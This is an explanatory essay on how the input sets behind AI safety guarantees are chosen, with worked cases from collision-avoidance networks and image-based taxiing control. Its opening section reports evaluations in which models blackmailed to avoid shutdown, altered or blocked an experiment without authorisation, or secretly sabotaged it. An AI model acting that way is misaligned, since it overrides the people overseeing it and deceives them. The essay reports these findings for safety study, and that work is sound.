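# Choosing the inputs over which guarantees about AI behaviour are claimed

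## What it means for a guarantee to hold over a set of inputs

A guarantee about an AI system is a claim that the system behaves as required on every input in a stated set, or at a stated rate over a stated distribution of inputs. Engineers arrive at guarantees by mathematical proof, by statistical sampling, or more loosely by running a batch of tests and reporting that nothing went wrong. With each method, someone has to choose the claimed set, which is the inputs, starting states or distribution that the claim covers. The deployment inputs are those the system receives in use, with the frequencies at which it receives them. The two are rarely the same, and the value of a guarantee depends largely on how they differ.

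Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude why* that since Claude Haiku 4.5 its language models "never engage in blackmail", whereas the earlier Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The claim covers one evaluation, a set of fictional scenarios in which a model acting as an autonomous agent could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. If the evaluation were not named, the claim would cover all inputs. Anthropic does not make that broader claim, and acknowledges on the same page that its auditing cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose catastrophic autonomous action.

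The company's own later work shows how much the omission matters. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer technical account, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios built like those of the evaluation. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) then introduced new scenarios, including one in which the model worked in an AI laboratory on an experiment it had objected to. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without authorisation in 13 of 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 11 of 20, though both told the team what they had done. None of this is blackmail, so it doesn't contradict the word "never" for the inputs it was about, but it does show that the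 word is a poor guide to related conduct on other inputs.

### Regions, distributions and lists

A guarantee can cover a region X of inputs, in which case it has the form "for every x in X, property P holds". In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) give the version for a neural network, which is to show that no input in a permitted set X leads to an output in a set of unsafe outputs. Such a result allows no exceptions within X, regardless of how often each input occurs.

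A standard example is local robustness, a proof that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. X is then a small ball around one input, such as a photograph. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes a problem with this choice. Researchers often limit the size of the change by a mathematical norm on the pixel values, whereas the changes a camera encounters come from rain, fog or somebody altering the scene. The ball is a good starting point because it is easy to define, but that does not justify considering only the ball.

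A claimed set can also be a distribution D, and the guarantee then reads "the failure rate under D is at most p". Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define such a rate for driverless cars. Their unit is the scenario, a described course of events with every parameter (speeds, positions, weather) filled in. The probability of failure per scenario is

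∫ I(x causes a failure) · Op(x) dx

where I equals one for a scenario in which the car fails and zero otherwise, and Op is the operational profile, meaning the relative frequency of each scenario in real operation. Change the profile and the rate changes, even if the car fails in exactly the same scenarios as before. An operational design domain, the written list of conditions in which a system is designed to work, is on their account a profile with the frequencies left out.

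The remaining form is a finite list of test cases. A result over a list is exact, and anyone can rerun the tests, but it covers only the cases on the list. To extend the result to other inputs, a tester needs an argument that they resemble the tested ones. For this, testers often offer a coverage figure, which measures how much of the input space the tests have reached. Zhao and colleagues are sceptical because a coverage criterion records which parts of the space the tests exercised but does not estimate the remaining risk, so a team can reach 100% on some criterion and still not know the probability of a crash.

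A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so even a single input in the set may not have one definite result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore uses 9,000 generated answers per model from 90 prompts, and reports a failure rate where an ordinary benchmark would report a pass or a fail.

### Starting states and feedback

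The guarantees discussed so far are open-loop properties, which concern one input and one output. A closed-loop property applies when outputs change the next inputs, as a steering command changes what the camera sees a moment later. Because the system partly produces its own inputs, an engineer cannot choose the whole sequence in advance, but can choose the initial-state set, the starting conditions from which the proof begins. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) describes the usual procedure. The system starts somewhere in a set X₀. The engineer computes the set of states it can occupy after each step up to step k, and checks that every state in those sets meets the safety requirement.

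Open-loop and closed-loop guarantees can hold over different sets of inputs, as an invented example shows. A vehicle is x metres from the centre of a cambered road, and each second the slope carries it outward by a fifth of that distance. A controller steers it back by half the distance each second, up to a maximum of one metre. The open-loop property "the controller always steers toward the centre" is true for every x. A vehicle that starts 4.9 metres out is at 4.88 metres after one second and 4.856 after two, and it eventually settles at the centre. One that starts 5.1 metres out moves to 5.12, then 5.144, and passes the ten-metre mark on the 22nd step. The closed-loop claim "the vehicle stays within ten metres of the centre" is therefore true only for starts up to five metres out, and checking individual steering commands would not reveal that limit.

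Software agents raise the same issue. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) treat a whole session as one trial. The input is the context in which the session opens (a task, the beginning of a prompt, the state of a computer environment), and the output may be everything the agent does afterwards, including tool calls. The inputs therefore form an initial-state set, although the paper does not use that term.

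### From the claimed set to the failure rate in use

Suppose there is a guarantee over a region X, and the question is how often the system will fail in deployment. Each deployment input lies either inside X or outside it. The failure rate is therefore the probability that an input is outside X and the system fails, plus the probability that it is inside X and the system fails. The guarantee contains no information about inputs outside X, so the cautious course is to count all of them as failures. This gives

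deployment failure rate ≤ P(input outside X) + P(input inside X and failure)

A perfect proof over a set of inputs X makes P(input inside X and failure) zero, but it doesn't change P(input outside X). If people use the system a million times a day and 99.9% of those uses fall inside X, the proof rules out failure in 999,000 of them. It doesn't cover the other 1,000, so the system might fail in all of them or in none.

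Suppose the developer has no proof for X, only a reliable estimate that the system fails on one in 100,000 inputs inside it. The bound then rises from 1,000 failures a day to about 1,010. If the developer instead keeps the proof and extends it to a larger region that holds 99.99% of uses, the bound falls to 100. At these numbers, replacing a good estimate with a proof lowers the bound by about ten failures a day, while enlarging the region lowers it by 900.

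Estimating P(input outside X) requires recording or predicting deployment inputs and counting how many fall outside X, because no analysis of the network can supply this probability. It depends on how the system is used, not on the volume of X, so X can fill nearly the whole space of possible inputs and still exclude most of what users send.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the step from proof to world as a formula:

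(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is a model of the system and x the material that went into its design, such as training data; together they have the proven property Ĝ. A is an assumption about u, a particular pairing of model and reality. If the assumption holds, the real system w in its environment e has the property G. If it fails, the theorem is still true of the model but no longer guarantees anything about the real system. One such assumption is that a deployment input lies in the claimed set. A sensor noisier than the model allows can also void the guarantee, even when its readings lie inside X, so "outside" in the inequality has to cover such cases too.

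The three researchers used this scheme to survey 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which are machines under software control such as cars, aircraft and robots. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, accounting for 27% of the labels they assigned. Many of the safety and robustness guarantees hold only from declared starting regions. This makes them hard to compare, because two methods labelled "robust" may cover regions that don't overlap. Readers may also assume a property holds globally when nobody has shown that it does. The researchers propose that authors state whether a guarantee depends on the starting state and, if it does, report the shape and size of the starting set and how the result changes as the set grows.

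"Many" is a loose description. Assumptions about a declared starting or operating set make up 6.0% of all the assumption labels. The researchers assigned the labels by hand and present their counts as descriptive. They also say that some omissions may reflect page limits and writing habits more than engineering practice. Still, the survey drew on papers with explicit guarantees, where one would expect the starting conditions to be clearest.

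### When the inputs cannot be listed

The most direct way to close the gap would be to check every input. This is at least imaginable for a system that takes seven numbers. Ten values for each number give 10⁷ (ten million) combinations, which a computer can check in under three hours at a thousand a second. But this grid misses the inputs between its points, and checking a finer one takes far longer. A hundred values for each number give 10¹⁴ combinations, which would take about three thousand years at the same speed. A proof over a region is attractive because it also covers the inputs between the points.

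A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible prompts exactly 100 tokens long, too many to check one by one however fast computers become. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that nobody would type, but nobody can specify exactly which ones people would type.

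The set of inputs can also be hard to define for a system that operates in the physical world. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. For a car in rush-hour city traffic, they argue, it may be impossible even to define all the variables of the environment. An engineer can err on the side of caution with a model that permits more behaviour than could really occur, but this is likely to produce so many false alarms that verification is useless in practice. They suggest looking for assumptions that the system can monitor as it runs. Monitoring lets the system react when an input falls outside the claimed set, though it does not reduce the share of inputs that do.

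When testers can neither check every input nor prove that the guarantee holds, they can sample. If a system has a true failure rate p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if n inputs produce no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. Three thousand trials without a failure support a rate of at most about one in a thousand, which still allows 1,000 failures a day in a system used a million times a day. Showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

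The rule holds only if the draws come from the deployment distribution. If a company's own staff write the 3,000 test prompts, the bound applies at best to prompts like the ones its staff write. Li, Hays and colleagues point out that AI testing differs in this way from much of software testing. Software testers typically aim for even coverage of the space of inputs and outputs, while a developer about to release an AI system wants coverage of how people will use it. *Science of Safe AI* adds that assumptions about input distributions may not hold in practice and that probabilistic methods work poorly when the distribution shifts.

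Tests drawn in the wrong proportions can still be useful. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a correction that divides the operating conditions into classes, assigns each existing test to its class, and re-weights the results by how probable each class is in operation. Suppose a car fails 9 of 900 tests in dry weather and 10 of 100 in rain, for a raw failure rate of 1.9%. If 30% of real driving takes place in rain, the corrected rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. The correction requires a reliable estimate of each class's probability and tests that are typical of their class. It cannot account for a class that has no tests.

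### Finding the worst case and estimating how often failures occur

Not every test set should imitate deployment. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any disturbance that makes a system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the first can be done without a model of how likely each disturbance is. A tester looking for any failure should choose the inputs that seem most likely to cause one, and the result is a counterexample. Estimating how often the system fails requires keeping inputs in the same proportions as in deployment. When there are attackers, past frequencies are a weak guide to future ones, because attackers pick inputs that cause failures.

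Software engineers call the two aims debug testing and acceptance testing, and Zhao and colleagues work out when each improves safety more. In their simplest case, a system has one fault, which causes failure in a fraction q of real scenarios, and engineers remove it once a test exposes it. After t tests drawn at random from real operation, the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)ᵗ. After t hand-picked tests, each with probability d of exposing the fault, it is q(1 − d)ᵗ, which is lower exactly when d is larger than q. If q is one in a thousand and engineers run a thousand tests, random drawing misses the fault 37% of the time. Hand-picked tests almost never miss it if d is one in a hundred, but they miss it 90% of the time if the testers have guessed wrongly and d is one in ten thousand.

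Finding many faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A clever search could remove many of these and barely change the failure rate.

The opposite mistake is to estimate how often failures occur from a set of inputs assembled to find them. In the laboratory scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers had developed that scenario by searching for failures and adjusting it against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They therefore describe their rates as rough, and treat 20 runs as enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model but too few to rank models by it. The runs do not measure how often an agent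 in real use would meet such a situation.

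## An aircraft collision-avoidance network that is safe or unsafe depending on the speeds assumed

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect impending mid-air collisions and advise how to avoid them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led its development as the successor to TCAS, which large airliners have long had to carry. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turning left or right. Its designers computed the best advice in advance for a grid of situations and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. The networks were an early prototype, but they have become one of the most popular benchmarks for methods that prove properties of neural networks.

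The system takes seven inputs about the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) and another aircraft nearby (the intruder). They are the distance between the two, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible outputs are a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second, and "clear of conflict" (no action is necessary). The designers allowed nine values for the time and trained 45 networks, one for each combination of time and previous advisory. Each network has 300 neurons, takes the other five inputs, and gives every advisory a score. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

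### Ten properties of a single advisory

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a new verification program of the same name on these networks. Given a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input, Reluplex searches it for a combination of input values for which the network violates a stated requirement. If the search finishes without finding one, the requirement holds throughout the box.

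They tested ten properties, all of them open-loop. One states that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying toward the ownship, "clear of conflict" must not have the best score. Its box is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction to the intruder within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π is exactly head-on
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second (ft/s)
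- intruder speed of at least 960 ft/s

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks on which the team tested it. The box covers about one part in 40 million of the volume over which the five inputs can vary. It is also one-sided. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder whose path tilts slightly the other way has a heading just above −π and falls outside the box. At these speeds, the gap between the aircraft closes at about 1,940 ft/s or more. If they are at the same altitude, they are less than a second from meeting, so the network's answer, though right throughout the box, comes too late for a turn of three degrees per second to affect whether they collide.

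Five more of the ten properties held on every network tested. Another held on 41 of 45 networks, and the search timed out on the other four. Reluplex also timed out on the property with the largest box, which covered the whole operating range of one network. That property required the network never to advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large. The remaining two properties failed. In one case the network disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to retrain it. The other property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory.

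The team chose the boxes itself, and two of its members, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on compressing the table into networks. The team looked for places where an engineer can say what the advice should be without calculating it. The networks should not advise needless turns, or strong turns when there is plenty of time, and their advice should be consistent within regions where a plot of sampled advisories showed only one. This is a sensible way to look for blunders, but it favours clear cases over the borders between advisories, where the right answer is harder to state. The team also does not explain the boxes' exact limits. None of the ten properties is about collisions, and Katz and colleagues say that further work would have to show that following the networks' advice avoids them.

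### Searching backward from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed-loop system to determine whether an encounter that starts with the aircraft far apart can end in a near mid-air collision, which they define as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation. Their initial-state set contains every encounter in which the aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. The aircraft running the system can fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s, and the intruder at 0 to 1,200 ft/s.

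Sheikhi and Bak (2023) explain in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* that these speed limits are the ranges the developers used to scale the inputs when training the networks. The full set of inputs over which safety is claimed therefore existed before anybody tried to prove the system safe, but a training range does not show what traffic a drone will meet.

Bak and Tran made the system's task easy by assuming perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that keeps its own speed constant and follows each advisory exactly and immediately. Real flights will violate these assumptions, which weakens any proof that relies on them. But a counterexample is more convincing under such assumptions, because a system that fails under ideal conditions also fails over any larger set of conditions that includes them.

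There are infinitely many possible states, so the method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. Every state in a grid cell then leads to the same advisory, and running the network once settles what the system does anywhere in that cell. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Cover all the collision states with cells. Only relative position matters, so the intruder can sit at the origin flying east. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees, this takes 1,267,200 cells.
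2. Take one cell and the command that was in force during the last second. Run the equations of motion backward by one second to get the exact set of states from which that command leads into the cell.
3. Split this set along the grid and run the networks on each piece, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before. Discard the pieces where the network would have issued a different command, since the system would not have flown from there into the collision.
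4. If any remaining piece lies beyond 60,760 feet, stop, because a valid starting state leads to a collision. Otherwise repeat from step 2 with the remaining pieces. If none remain, no encounter can reach that collision cell.

If the backward search from every collision cell runs out of predecessors, the system with rounded inputs is safe. Searching backward takes less computation because the collision states fill a circle only 1,000 feet across, while the starting states surround the ownship at a distance of ten nautical miles.

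When the search finds a path to a collision, Bak and Tran take a starting point from it and replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, the rounding caused the apparent collision, so Bak and Tran halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this procedure must end with either a proof for some rounded version or a collision in the original system.

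Bak and Tran's method usually found a real collision in less than a minute over the full operating range. In one encounter, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. The other encounter they describe is more worrying, because the ownship was already moving away from the path of an intruder approaching from behind when the system turned it back into that path. Developers often rate such systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without them. A system can score well by preventing many collisions, even if it causes a few that would not otherwise have happened.

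### How the answer changes with speed

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried narrower speed ranges. Their results for the same 45 networks were:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Collisions with the original networks |
| 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Proof of safety with rounded inputs (3.7 million cases, 32 minutes) |
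| 950–1,000 | 0–1,200 | Collision with the original networks at an own speed of 964.1 |
| 100–1,200 | slow intruders only | Collision with the original networks at an intruder speed of 390.1 |
| exactly 200 | exactly 185 | Proof of safety with rounded inputs (38,400 cases, 61 seconds) |

A developer who reported only the range from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, or only the fixed speeds of 200 and 185, could truthfully say that a mathematical proof had shown the rounded system to be safe. Bak and Tran report all five results, and they included the fixed speeds only to compare their running time with that of an earlier method. Lowering the bottom of the range from 1,000 to 950 ft/s changed the result from safe to unsafe. Shifting a boundary like this is a useful way to check whether somebody chose a set to make the system look good.

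The speed range covered by the proof is also an odd choice for unmanned aircraft. A speed of 1,000 ft/s is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than airliners cruise. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, so for most of them nearly every input in deployment would fall outside the set the guarantee covers.

Bak and Tran's safety proof for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s applies to a system that rounds the networks' inputs, not to the original networks. The proof divides the inputs into cells that are 250 feet wide in both directions and span 50 ft/s of each speed and 1.5 degrees of heading. It runs the network at only one point per cell, and the original network may well give different advice at another point in the same cell. One solution is to prove something about the original network, which Bak and Tran's method does not do. The other is to build the rounding into the aircraft's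 software, so that the system in the air is the one in the proof. Bak and Tran suggest that this could be attractive for certification, though it usually makes performance slightly worse.

The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 ft/s each, the gap between them shrinks by 2,400 feet from one check to the next, more than twice the width of the collision zone. Bak and Tran mention known techniques for extending the analysis to continuous time but did not apply them.

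The collision with a slow intruder probably happened because −π and π are at opposite ends of the network's input range, although both mean straight behind the ownship. A few seconds before the collision, as the direction to the intruder passed from −π to π, the advice jumped from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. A guarantee over a box of inputs on only one side of that jump, such as the head-on box of Katz and colleagues, does not cover what happens when the direction crosses it.

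### What random simulation found

Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters to see whether ordinary testing would have found the same failures. They drew starting states uniformly from the operating range in batches of 1.5 million, the number of encounters in an earlier evaluation of the system. They ran a hundred batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and a hundred with changing altitude.

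The level-flight batches averaged 17.07 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. The batches with changing altitude averaged 0.07, or about one in 21 million. At that rate, roughly 93% of batches would contain no collision. A tester who ran one clean batch could apply the rule of three and report a failure rate of at most one in 500,000. That bound would be correct for encounters drawn this way, but the tester would not learn that the system could fail.

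The simulations also understated the range of speeds at which collisions can occur. In 150 million simulated level-flight encounters, no collision involved an own speed above 452.3 ft/s, but the backward search found one at 881.6 ft/s. When altitude changed, the highest own speed in a collision was 343.0 ft/s in the simulations and 964.1 ft/s in the backward search. Someone using the simulations to set a minimum safe speed might have chosen about 450 ft/s, less than half the highest speed at which the backward search found a collision.

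None of these rates is an estimate for real flights, because real aircraft speeds are not uniformly distributed between 0 and 1,200 ft/s. The earlier evaluation drew its encounters from a statistical model of how aircraft manoeuvre and included sensor noise. It estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000 per encounter. That is closer to the figure an operator needs, but it cannot show whether the noise or the system's logic caused the near collisions. The backward search shows that the logic alone can cause a collision, but not how often it will.

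The assumption that the intruder flies straight matters at least as much as the speeds. Sheikhi and Bak ran a million simulations with every starting variable random and the intruder flying straight, then repeated them with the intruder in a constant turn. Collisions became roughly fifty times as frequent or more, depending on the direction and sharpness of the turn. An intruder that is faster than the ownship and deliberately turns toward it can always cause a collision, so no proof of safety could cover every manoeuvre. In 2023 they thought available tools could not yet verify the full closed-loop system. Rounding the inputs makes verification easier, but they warn that it may not work for controllers with more inputs, since each additional input multiplies the number of cells.

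### Computing the set from the requirement

Bak and Tran started from a range of speeds and asked whether the system was safe there. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead started from the requirement that no collision occur and calculated the situations in which a given advisory satisfies it. They studied the airliner version of ACAS X, whose advisories tell pilots to climb or descend. They call these situations the advisory's safe region. If the other aircraft is inside that region, following the advisory cannot lead to a near mid-air collision, which for this system means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

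Their longer account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), derives the region for an advisory to climb. Suppose the ownship has vertical speed v and the advisory is to climb at a rate of at least u. The pilot accelerates upward at a rate of at least a until reaching u. After t seconds the ownship has therefore gained at least the height

H(t) = vt + at²/2 while it is accelerating, and H(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

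Let the intruder be at horizontal distance r and relative height h, with the horizontal gap closing at speed c. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every future time t,

|r − ct| > 500 or h < H(t) − 100.

Whenever the two aircraft are close horizontally, the intruder must be more than 100 feet below the lowest height the ownship could have reached.

Suppose an ownship in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, with an intruder at the same height. If the pilot responds at once with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the ownship needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. At a closing speed of 1,000 ft/s, the intruder is in the safe region if it is more than about 6,050 feet away. At 500 ft/s, that distance falls to about 3,280 feet. The formula gives the boundary for any speed, so nobody has to choose a speed range. It also shows which situations no advisory can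 save, such as when two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude are too close for any manoeuvre to work. A claim of safety over all situations would therefore be false for every possible system.

The researchers used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to prove that no near mid-air collision occurs as long as every advisory respects its safe region. Prebet and Platzer (2026) point out in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* that this result depends entirely on how the researchers define the region. The paper's method transfers the proof from the original definition to a version that a computer can check quickly, and it needs 16 proof commands where the earlier transfer took over 200.

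ACAS X takes its advice from a table that its designers optimised separately, so a theorem about safe regions does not show that the advice is safe. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), the same group therefore compared the regions with the advice stored at the table's grid points. They proved parts of the table safe. Elsewhere they found situations in which following the advice could lead to a near mid-air collision, and they reported these to the development team. Not all of these situations are necessarily dangerous, because the comparison rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, while ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. The 2016 account therefore also accepts advisories that a later one can correct.

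Engineers who compute the set still have to choose the assumptions behind it. Jeannin and colleagues assume that the ownship has exact data on all positions and speeds, that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, and that the intruder also keeps its vertical speed constant. For most advisories, they also assume that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more. The comparison leaves out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for instance when the ground is near. One can dispute each assumption by looking at how pilots and aircraft behave, which is easier than deciding whether 1,000 ft/s is a fair lower limit.

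Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) combined the two approaches in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They used the equations for safe or correctable advisories to find the regions where each advisory would be unsafe although a safer one existed, rather than choosing boxes by hand. They then used Reluplex to search those regions for inputs on which a network gives the unsafe advisory. For a simplified system that advises climbs and descents, they ran 42,032 searches, of which 3,957 (more than 9%) found a counterexample. Some were serious, such as a network advising "clear of conflict" when a collision was imminent.

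Many others lay on the border between two advisories. At some borders, "climb" is safe only on one side and "descend" only on the other, so a network must switch between them at exactly the right place. No approximation will do that perfectly, and the researchers concluded that the requirement was too strict. They proposed checking only situations where at least two advisories are safe. This would remove many spurious failures, but it would also exclude from the guarantee the situations with the least room for error, where only one advisory works. Anyone using the relaxed version would need to report how large the omitted part is and how often aircraft enter it.

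Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, drop the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, and prove that from certain starting situations the ownship can always avoid a collision, whatever the intruder does within its limits. The proof still depends on those limits, because the ownship must be able to overcome the worst manoeuvre that the intruder's maximum vertical acceleration allows. They acknowledge that the proof cannot work if the intruder is strictly more manoeuvrable, so a drone that meets a fighter aircraft may be outside the claimed set even if both start far apart.

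### Sets that a system never leaves

A forward-invariant set is a set of states that a system never leaves after entering. If the set contains no unsafe state, a system that starts inside it stays safe forever. For the invented vehicle on a cambered road, the strip within five metres of the centre is such a set. To prove that a set is forward-invariant, it is enough to show that one step from any state in the set ends in the set, because the same then holds for every later step.

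Finding such a set is difficult when a neural network controls the system. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) presents a method for a regulator who receives a finished controller from a vendor and cannot retrain it. The available verification program can check the one-step condition only for boxes, but the sets needed are rarely boxes. The method therefore trains a second, invertible network that distorts the space of states until a box looks forward-invariant. The verification program then checks whether the box is forward-invariant. If it is, inverting the distortion gives the corresponding set of real states.

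The method found a set for each of the 45 controllers tested. Twenty balanced a pendulum, twenty balanced a pole on a cart, and five flew a simplified model of an aircraft that takes off vertically. An adapted version of an earlier method found none. The proof holds for a mathematical model with discrete time steps, so it also relies on that model being accurate and on the error between steps being small enough.

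The guarantee is useful only if the system starts inside the set, and some of the sets are small. For the pendulum and the cart, they ranged from 3.7% to 150.4% of the size that experts had asked for. For the aircraft model, they ranged from 0.016% to 0.025%. The aircraft sets look much larger when each variable is viewed separately, since the typical set spanned more than half of the desired range in five of the six dimensions. But the sets have irregular shapes, and most combinations of individually acceptable values lie outside them. An operator would have to check the whole starting state against the set, because a list of permitted ranges would allow many starting states that the proof does not cover. Song and colleagues do not know how large the sets could have been, so it is unclear whether the aircraft controllers are safe only in these small sets or whether the method found only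 part of a larger one.

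## A camera-guided aircraft, where the set of realistic images cannot be written down

The collision-avoidance networks take a few numbers as input, and an engineer can give each one a lower and an upper limit. Limits on each number are not enough to describe realistic camera images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and almost every combination of them is noise that no camera would record. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that verification in which every pixel can range from black to white always produces counterexamples, such as images without any texture, which experts reject because nothing like them occurs in practice. A useful proof needs a smaller set of images, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that there is no established way to describe mathematically the range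 of images a system might encounter.

TaxiNet, a network that guides an aircraft along a runway, is small enough for researchers to have tried anyway. Its images come from a flight simulator and show the view from the right wing of a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan. Software converts each picture to grey and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels. From these 128 numbers the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between its nose and the direction of the runway. A fixed rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, about 10³⁰⁸ such images are possible. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that specifying the plausible ones would mean defining every image in pixel space that looks like a runway. (This is Sydney Katz, not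 Guy Katz, the first author of *Reluplex*.)

### Small balls around test images

The most common substitute is the small ball that local robustness proofs use. Around an image x₀, a ball of radius ε contains every image x for which

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

For a network such as TaxiNet, which outputs a measurement, local robustness means that the output changes by no more than a stated amount within the ball. Researchers usually write the ball's radius, ε, as a fraction of the brightness scale, so a radius of 2/255 lets every pixel get darker or lighter by up to two of the 255 steps between black and white.

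Such a proof covers every change of that size, including any that an attacker might compute, but it does not show that the answer is correct. A robust network can still be wrong because, as *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) observes, only the image at the centre has a label from a person.

A collection of balls is also a poor substitute for the set of runway images. If the aircraft moves sideways until the white edge line shifts by one pixel, the pixel the line has left darkens by perhaps a hundred steps, so the new image is far outside a ball with a radius of two. The ball contains about 5¹²⁸, or 10⁸⁹, images, but they all show the original view with slightly different speckle. A proof for the balls around ten thousand test images therefore covers only those ten thousand views, not the views between them. Anyone who applies the result to real use assumes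 that each deployment image lies within ε of a correctly labelled test image. They could check this by counting how many newly collected images fall inside a ball, but for a moving camera and the usual radii, the count would probably be close to zero.

Larger balls would cover more, but robustness over them is harder to achieve. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained for a radius of 2/255 classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a verifier can prove that the answer stays correct across the whole ball for 66.0% of the test images. For the same type of network trained for 8/255, still a faint change, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

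The competition compares verification programs. In 2026 its regular track set 3,373 problems, some about images and others about systems such as aircraft and power grids. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up solved 92%. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

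Many of the people who proposed problems picked them to challenge the verifiers, so these percentages are not estimates of how often networks are safe. For one pair of image networks, the proposers discarded images for which an automated attack found a counterexample or a simple method found a proof. The input sets can also be very small. One benchmark tests robustness to camera movement over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

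### A generator in place of the camera

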